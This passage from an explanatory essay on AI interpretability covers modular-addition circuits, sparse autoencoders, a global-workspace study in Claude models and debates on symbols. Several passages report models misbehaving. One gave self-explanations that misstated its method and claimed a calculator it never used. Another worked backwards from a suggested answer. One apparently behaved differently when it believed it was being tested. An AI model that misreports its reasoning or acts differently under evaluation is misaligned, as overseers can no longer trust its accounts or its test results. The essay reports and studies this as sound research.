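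Unlike Putnam's result, the new one applies only to algorithms for a task that the network already performs, so it gives no reason to think that a rock can add. In Marr's terms, the algorithm remains undetermined even though the computation is settled. Response times likewise did not distinguish serial from parallel memory search.

One reply is to restrict the maps, usually to linear ones. This is sensible because the next unit in a network starts by taking a weighted sum, so it can easily use information that a weighted sum can extract. Many studies of language models have found variables this way, and Geiger and colleagues know of no case in which a pretrained large language model stores such a variable non-linearly. But Róbert Csordás and colleagues showed in 2024 that small networks trained to repeat sequences do use non-linear representations, which a linear search would miss. A restricted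 search may therefore miss real representations, while an unrestricted one can find almost anything, which is the dilemma that Sutter and colleagues refer to in their title. They also report that linear maps sometimes predicted the outcomes of swaps more accurately than the model performed its own task, so even a linear map may learn part of the task. One precaution is to repeat the search on a network with random weights and distrust the original result if the search does equally well there.

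Another reply is to require that a map generalise to new cases. A map that works as a look-up table should fail on cases outside the table, as the map for the language models did with new names. Geiger and colleagues treat generalisation as central to explanation. If a child compares shapes and faces by the natural algorithm, she should also be able to compare arrows that point up or down, once she can tell them apart. They cite work by Jing Huang and colleagues, who found that locating an algorithm's variables with linear maps helped to predict how a model would behave on new versions of a task. If the task is to judge whether a price lies between two numbers, a new version might give the price in Turkish lira.

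Generalisation is the best of these tests because it gives a reason to believe that the algorithm is in the network and not in the map. However, more than one algorithm can pass it. The adding network with three units passes both as adding *a* and *b* first and as adding *b* and *c* first, whatever numbers we try.

In such cases we could accept several correct descriptions. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which make identical predictions. An engineer who only wants to predict and control a network may be satisfied with any explanation that lets her do so. Geiger and colleagues are willing to say that a network implements every algorithm that passes under some translation, but they deny that all of these explain its behaviour well.

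Accepting both descriptions seems reasonable for the three-unit network, where it makes no further difference which pair the network adds first. It is less satisfying for memory search, where recordings could show whether the comparisons overlap. If two descriptions disagree about anything measurable, accepting both would end the investigation too early.

### Lessons from neuroscience

Some researchers think neuroscientists' experience could help people who study artificial networks avoid these problems. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, warn against treating the location of a process as an explanation of it. They cite work on a language model in which researchers had located layers that carried factual information, but changing those layers edited the facts less effectively than expected.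 Vilas and colleagues suggest that a step-by-step account of how the model retrieves a fact might have led to a better prediction.

They also recommend choosing the parts of a system by how well they match the operations in a theory. Neuroscientists had long proposed that listeners divide speech into segments, and they made progress by studying rhythms in large groups of neurons instead of detailed wiring. In artificial networks, a combination of units may likewise be a better part than a single unit. They doubt that researchers can start without a theory, by mapping the smallest components and working upwards. Neuroscientists who hoped that complete wiring diagrams would explain the brain's abilities were disappointed, partly because circuits and abilities rarely match one to one.

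He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) make a similar proposal based on Marr's three levels, using deception by AI systems as an example. At the computational level, researchers would ask what counts as lying for such a system and what determines whether it lies. At the algorithmic level, they would ask how it represents the truth and the intention to deceive, and how it combines them. At the implementation level, they would look for the units involved. He and colleagues say that most interpretability research has concentrated on the implementation level and neglected the computational one. This warning is useful because a researcher without a definition of lying can't tell whether the units she has found are involved in it.

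Both papers propose research programmes but don't show that they work. In 2025, Méloux and colleagues recommended Vilas's framework as a promising way to handle conflicting explanations, because it requires an explanation to pass several kinds of test. They did not apply it to their own networks, so their experiments don't show whether it would have narrowed down the thousands of explanations they found.

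## What computations have been found inside artificial neural networks?

Researchers studying an artificial neural network usually start with a description of what it might compute, such as a known method of adding numbers or a theory from psychology. Some of these descriptions fit, at least partly, and others had to be replaced. Small networks trained to add learn a method based on trigonometry. One language model added two numbers by a different method from the one in its explanation. Newer language models have internal states with several of the properties that psychologists attribute to a "global workspace". Researchers have tested these claims by intervening on the networks, but more than one description of the same network can pass such tests.

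### Adding numbers on a circle

Modular addition returns to 0 at a fixed number, the modulus. A clock has a modulus of 12, so a three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers, the type of network behind large language models, to add with a modulus of 113. The networks were trained on only 30 percent of the possible pairs of numbers. They soon memorised these but did badly on the other pairs until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when their accuracy on those other pairs rose to nearly 100 percent. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

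Nanda and colleagues then worked out how a trained network gets its answers. It places each number on a circle, like the hours on a clock face, and adds the angles. It holds each angle as a cosine and a sine, and combines them by two identities from trigonometry:

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y*.

On a clock face, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. The cosines are 0.5 and 0, and the sines are −0.87 and 1. The cosine of their sum is 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87, and the sine is (−0.87) × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The angle with that cosine and sine is 30 degrees, or 1 o'clock.

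The network scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the total, so the right answer scores 1. But with 113 numbers on a circle, neighbours are only about 3 degrees apart, so the number next to the right answer would score 0.998. The network avoids this problem by using five circles, on which consecutive numbers are 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 places apart. On the first circle, the number next to the right answer scores only 0.71, but the number eight above the right answer scores 0.998. On the second circle, that number scores −0.99. If all five circles count equally, the right answer's scores add up to 5, while the scores of the number eight above it add up to about 1.4.

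The network's weights and activity varied in waves that matched these five circles. When the researchers removed the five frequencies of these waves, performance fell to chance, but removing the other 95 percent of frequencies improved it slightly.

### One algorithm or two?

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) reported that similar networks can learn a different algorithm from the same data. They called Nanda's method the Clock and the new one the Pizza. The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions, which lies inside the circle, instead of adding their angles. For 10 and 3 on a clock face, the midpoint is on a line through the centre at 15 degrees, half the angle of the answer. The midpoint for 11 and 2, which also add up to 1, is on the same line but further out. The lines for different answers divide the circle like slices of pizza,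 so the network can find the answer from the line the midpoint is on.

This method fails when the two inputs are opposite each other on the clock. The midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8, although the first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 10. In general, the Pizza score is the Clock score multiplied by |cos(half the angle between the inputs)|, which is 0.71 for 11 and 2, 0.26 for 10 and 3, and 0 for 1 and 7. Using several circles reduces the problem, because numbers opposite each other on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues left one network with a single circle, it got 32.8 percent of sums right, and with three circles it got 91.4 percent.

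The two networks differed in attention, the part of a transformer that controls how much the information at one position affects another. The standard network could use attention to multiply its inputs, as the Clock requires. The other network had fixed attention. Its output scores depended on the distance between the inputs, and the Pizza formula explained about 99 percent of their variance on each circle, compared with about 75 percent for the Clock formula.

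Later work has revised the conclusions of both studies. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argued that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of one more abstract algorithm, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. That theorem lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Exact remainders don't help when the modulus is prime, as 113 is, but each circle still narrows the answer to a group of likely numbers, and the right answer is the number that all the groups share.

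Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) concluded in *On the geometry and topology of representations* that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in practice. They studied two trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, one classed as a Clock and the other as a Pizza, and analyzed all the neurons that use the same circle as a group. In both networks, the signals reaching these neurons formed the filled disc that results from adding two points, as in the Pizza.

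Whether this counts as one algorithm or two depends partly on how finely we describe the networks. But if Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right, their revision keeps the circles and final scores in Nanda's account and makes a real change to the step between them. Nanda's group may have misdescribed that step despite having complete access to the network and good evidence from interventions. The revised version also looks more like the fly's travel-direction circuit, which adds vectors too.

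A description can also fail because researchers have arranged the data in an unhelpful way. Networks that learn modular multiplication had seemed to use a messier algorithm that involved every frequency at once. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this to an analysis designed for addition. With a modulus of 7, the successive powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. Numbering the places from 0 puts 2 at place 2 and 6 at place 3. These places add up to 5, and the number at place 5 is 5, which is also the remainder when 2 × 6 is divided by 7. In this order, multiplying numbers means adding their places, and the network's activity again consists of a few simple waves.

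### How a language model adds

These small networks were trained only on sums, whereas large language models learn arithmetic from text that also contains explanations of how to do it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths. One estimated the rough size of the answer, about 92, and the other used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. Together the two paths gave 95.

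When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens, but the researchers had traced a different procedure. Nothing in the model's training requires its explanation to match its calculation. It had learned to explain addition from what people write about it, and it had learned to add through weight changes that made its predictions more accurate.

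Both methods give the answer 95, and even a wrong answer might not show which one was used. A pupil who forgets to carry the 1 gets 85, but so would a model whose rough estimate was ten too low. Self-reports have also misled psychologists. Sternberg's students said they rehearsed the digits silently, but they searched their memory much too fast for that. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps* reports that in other tests, the same model claimed to use a calculator when it had guessed. When the problem came with a suggested answer, the model worked backwards from it while writing out what looked like a solution.

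Behaviour can also make an algorithm look absent when a network contains much of it. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) describes networks that learned modular addition from data with many wrong answers and got 0.40 percent of sums right. The researchers extracted the angles encoded in the weights and used them to build tidied-up networks, which got 95.8 percent right. Some of that success comes from the tidying, since the researchers supplied the form of the algorithm, but the angles came from the failing networks.

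The traced account of Claude's addition is also incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues traced a simplified replacement for the model and reported that the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Research on other models suggests how the path for the last digit might work. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, a curve that circles while moving forward. A number's position on the helix can give both its place in a cycle, such as its last digit, and its overall size.

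Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that these models add by the Clock algorithm. Their proposal is worth re-examining because the Clock account of small networks has been revised. Goodfire, an interpretability company, describes a model that answers a question about months by doing several modular sums in parallel. To add 6 and 8, it gets 4 on a circle with ten places and 4 on a circle with five. Both results fit 4 as well as 14, so the model needs further circles to tell them apart.

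### Are sparse-autoencoder features the network's own units?

To trace a path for "6 and 9", Lindsey and colleagues had to decide what counts as a part of the network. A single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers look for patterns across many units. A common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activity from a long list of patterns, called features, using only a few at a time. Lindsey and colleagues used a closely related tool.

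Some features clearly affect behaviour. In 2024, Anthropic researchers found one for the Golden Gate Bridge in an earlier Claude model. When they strengthened it, the model mentioned the bridge in unrelated answers.

It is much less clear that the network itself uses the features an autoencoder finds. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same network activity from different random starting points and found that only about 30 percent of the features were shared. Patrick Leask and colleagues split features further, breaking one for "Einstein" into features such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Thomas Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on transformers with random weights. The features scored about as well on automated interpretability tests as those from trained transformers, so a feature can be interpretable without reflecting anything the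 network has learned.

The way autoencoders learn helps to explain this. An autoencoder must use few features, so if red things in the data are often square, it does better with a single feature for "red square" than with separate features for "red" and "square", even if the network processes colour and shape separately. Circles are a different problem. Describing a position on a circle takes two directions, and an autoencoder may cut the circle into fragments such as "ends in 6". Features are useful for finding things to intervene on, but current evidence doesn't support treating them as the network's basic units.

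### A workspace inside a language model

Global workspace theory is a psychological account of why people can report and reason about only some of what their brains process. According to the theory, many specialised processes run in parallel without awareness, and information becomes conscious when it enters a limited shared workspace, from which many other processes can use it. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for a similar workspace in several Claude models.

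They began with information that a model is ready to put into words. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in activity there would affect the model's final layer, now and later in the text, and averaged the effect over 1,000 prompts:

*J* = average of ∂(final activity) / ∂(activity at this layer).

The averaging removes effects that depend on a particular context. Combining *J* with the model's last step, which turns activity into words, gives a direction in the layer's activity for each word in the vocabulary. The researchers call this tool the Jacobian lens, and they use the term J-space for the activity that a few of these directions can account for. They tested the lens by reading which words were active and by swapping one word's direction for another's.

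| Property | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Report | The model thinks of a sport, and the researchers swap "soccer" for "rugby" | It says it thought of rugby |
| Control | The model concentrates on citrus fruit while copying an unrelated sentence | "Orange" becomes the most active word |
| Reasoning | The model gives the number of legs of the animal that spins webs, and the researchers swap "spider" for "ant" | The answer changes from 8 to 6 |
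| General use | The researchers make the same swap of "France" for "China" in several questions | The capital, language and continent all change |
| Selectivity | The model reads a Spanish passage, and the researchers swap "Spanish" for "French" | Asked for an author in that language, it names Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but it still continues the passage in Spanish |

The swap worked less consistently across many trials than in these illustrative examples. On 50 questions that required an unstated intermediate step, like the one about the spider, it produced the expected answer 70 percent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the test of general use, it did so in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the swap's strength.

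The best evidence that the J-space is special comes from comparing it with the rest of the activity. The part of a concept's pattern inside the J-space accounted for only 6 to 7 percent of the variance. Swapping that part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials, while swapping the rest did so in only 5 percent. When the researchers suppressed the ten most active directions at each position, the model could still judge whether a text was positive or negative, but it failed almost all questions with an intermediate step. Its performance on mathematics problems suffered less if it wrote out its working, presumably because the written text then held what the J-space otherwise would.

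As Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, representations of 21, 42 and 49 became most active in successively later layers. The schoolbook description therefore fits the order of these operations, even though Claude 3.5 Haiku did not use the schoolbook method to add two numbers.

### Objections to the workspace

Gurnee and colleagues recognise that their method partly guarantees the result about verbal report, because they chose the directions for their effect on words. The results about reasoning and general use are more informative, since the method does not guarantee that the "spider" direction will help the model count legs. The method still favours concepts with one-word names, because each direction belongs to a single vocabulary item. Swapping number words worked poorly, either because the model handles small numbers outside the workspace or because it represents them in a form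 that the lens does not detect.

The claim that "automatic" tasks bypass the workspace risks being circular. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that an automatic task, for a language model, could be defined as one that doesn't depend on the J-space, but this would make the claim true by definition. To test the claim, someone would have to classify the tasks in advance, for instance by whether people can do them while distracted.

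The match with the brain is also incomplete. In the theory, separate specialised processors compete to enter the workspace, which sends information back to them through loops. Gurnee and colleagues did not find clearly separate processors, and the information they studied passes through the layers in one direction. They did find something like "ignition", the sudden all-or-none response that the theory predicts when information enters the workspace. When they blended the inputs for two countries, activity in early layers changed gradually with the proportions of the blend, but from a little over a third of the way through the network it switched abruptly from one country to the other. However, successive layers could sharpen the blend without a workspace, and Gurnee and colleagues say it is unclear whether the competition resembles the brain's.

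Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the neural version of global workspace theory, responded in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). Anthropic's team changed its report partly in answer to their questions, so the published tests already reflect some outside criticism. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the models have experiences. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an explainer that reproduces a small example on an open model, says the findings neither demonstrate subjective experience nor rule it out. The main interventions still need independent replication because the company that makes the models ran them.

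### Reading beliefs instead of words

A list of active words leaves out which word fills which role, so it doesn't specify a thought. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), David Chalmers proposes that researchers try to read a system's propositional attitudes, states such as believing that it is raining or wanting the door to be shut. One ambitious goal he describes is "thought logging", a running record of everything a system believes, wants or considers. He leaves open whether such states in a machine are beliefs in the full human sense.

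Chalmers thinks existing methods provide only part of this. Sparse autoencoders mostly find concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and don't show how the concepts combine into a claim. A probe, a decoder trained to detect one kind of information, can test whether a model treats a sentence as true, but a researcher has to choose the sentence first. A model's written reasoning consists of propositions, but it may not describe the process that produced the answer.

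The workspace study comes close in one case to what Chalmers wants. During some safety tests, words such as "fake" and "fictional" were active inside the model although it wrote nothing of the kind. When the researchers suppressed them, the model sometimes behaved maliciously in ways it had not before. This suggests that the model had believed the situation was a test, since removing such a belief could well change its behavior. But "fake" might have referred only to a single email in the story, or the model might have been considering the possibility of a test without accepting it. To separate these readings, researchers would have to identify what the word referred to and what attitude the model had towards that idea.

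### Do networks merely implement symbols?

People can rearrange the parts of one thought to form another, an ability Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn called systematicity. In 1988, they argued that a neural network without this ability is a poor model of the mind, and that a network with it merely implements a classical system of symbols, so psychologists can study the symbols and ignore the network.

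In *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, McGrath and Russin (2024) accept that networks might implement the structures that psychologists have proposed, but argue that the networks would still be informative. They compare cognitive scientists to someone trying to learn the rules of chess by watching a game. Chess doesn't depend on what the pieces are made of, but the observer can learn something from their shapes. If all the pieces in the front row look alike, they probably move alike, and only someone who already knows the rules can safely ignore such clues.

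They also think that the objection uses "implementation" in two senses. In the strict sense, someone has specified every step in advance, and the network either follows those steps or fails. In the loose sense, a network implements something like "compositional structure", which leaves many details open. Fodor and Pylyshyn can be confident that a systematic network is an implementation only in the loose sense, but their conclusion that we can learn nothing from the network requires the strict one.

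The first half of the dilemma looks weaker than it did in 1988. *From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) describes a test from the philosopher Gareth Evans. A language with ten names and ten predicates has 100 simple sentences, and a speaker could understand them by combining words or by memorising every sentence. If we teach the speaker one sentence with an eleventh name, only a speaker who combines words should understand the other nine sentences with that name.

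In 2023, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a standard transformer on many small invented languages. The network then combined newly introduced words about as well as people did, and made some of the same mistakes. But it failed when the correct output was longer than those it had trained on. Ordinary networks can therefore learn a good deal of systematicity, though this one lacked the unlimited kind a classical system would have.

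The evidence from inside networks doesn't fully fit either side of the dilemma. The same direction for "China" could replace the one for "France" in questions about capitals, languages and continents, much as a symbol keeps its meaning in different sentences. But the direction spreads over many units, and doubling the strength of the swap made it succeed more often, whereas a classical symbol is either present or absent. The swap also failed in many trials, perhaps because the model only approximates a symbol system or because the lens is inexact. Language models seem to contain reusable parts without being classical symbol systems, which is roughly what Piccinini expects of brains.

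Modular addition shows even more clearly why it is misleading to say that a network "merely" implements a function. Researchers knew that Nanda's network added numbers modulo 113 before they examined its internals, but nobody could have inferred from this that it represents the numbers as angles on circles.

### Where the comparison with brains holds

Research on artificial networks, like research on brains, uses evidence from decoding, intervention and connections. It also has some of the same problems. Averages can hide what single units do, and explanations can change with the method of analysis. McGrath and Russin note that deep networks predict human brain responses well in several areas, including vision and language. This suggests that networks and brains carry some of the same information, though they may process it by different algorithms.

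The most obvious difference is that researchers have complete access to artificial networks. They can also train the same network hundreds of times, as Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues did, to find out which features of an algorithm are accidents of one training run. Neuroscientists can compare individuals and species, but they can't rerun a brain's development from a chosen starting point with exactly the same experience.

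Language models also don't provide independent evidence that any intelligent system would develop human-like phrases or something like a workspace, because they are trained on human text. People have written at length about grammar, arithmetic and their own thoughts, so a model that develops either may have picked it up from that writing. The circles in the small networks that add are better evidence that the task itself favours a particular solution, because those networks were trained only on numbers.

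Language models also learn differently from people. Rothschild (2026) points out in *The New Associationism* that they train on vastly more data than any person encounters, use learning algorithms with no known biological implementation, and fail in ways that people don't. He still considers them a reasonable provisional model of human learning, because language models and people face similar tasks and we lack a well-developed theory of how people learn. But he leaves it to developmental psychologists and neuroscientists to establish whether the model is good.

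Artificial networks lack the brain's evolved biology. Their units don't release chemicals, run short of energy or have to keep a body alive, and they inherited no circuits that served other purposes in earlier species. The brain's biology may therefore rule out algorithms that a network can use, or provide mechanisms that a network lacks. In the Claude models, information became available for many uses without the loops that global workspace theory describes. Such loops may be unnecessary for the abilities that Gurnee and colleagues tested, but neuroscientists would have to interrupt them in a brain to find out whether people depend on them.
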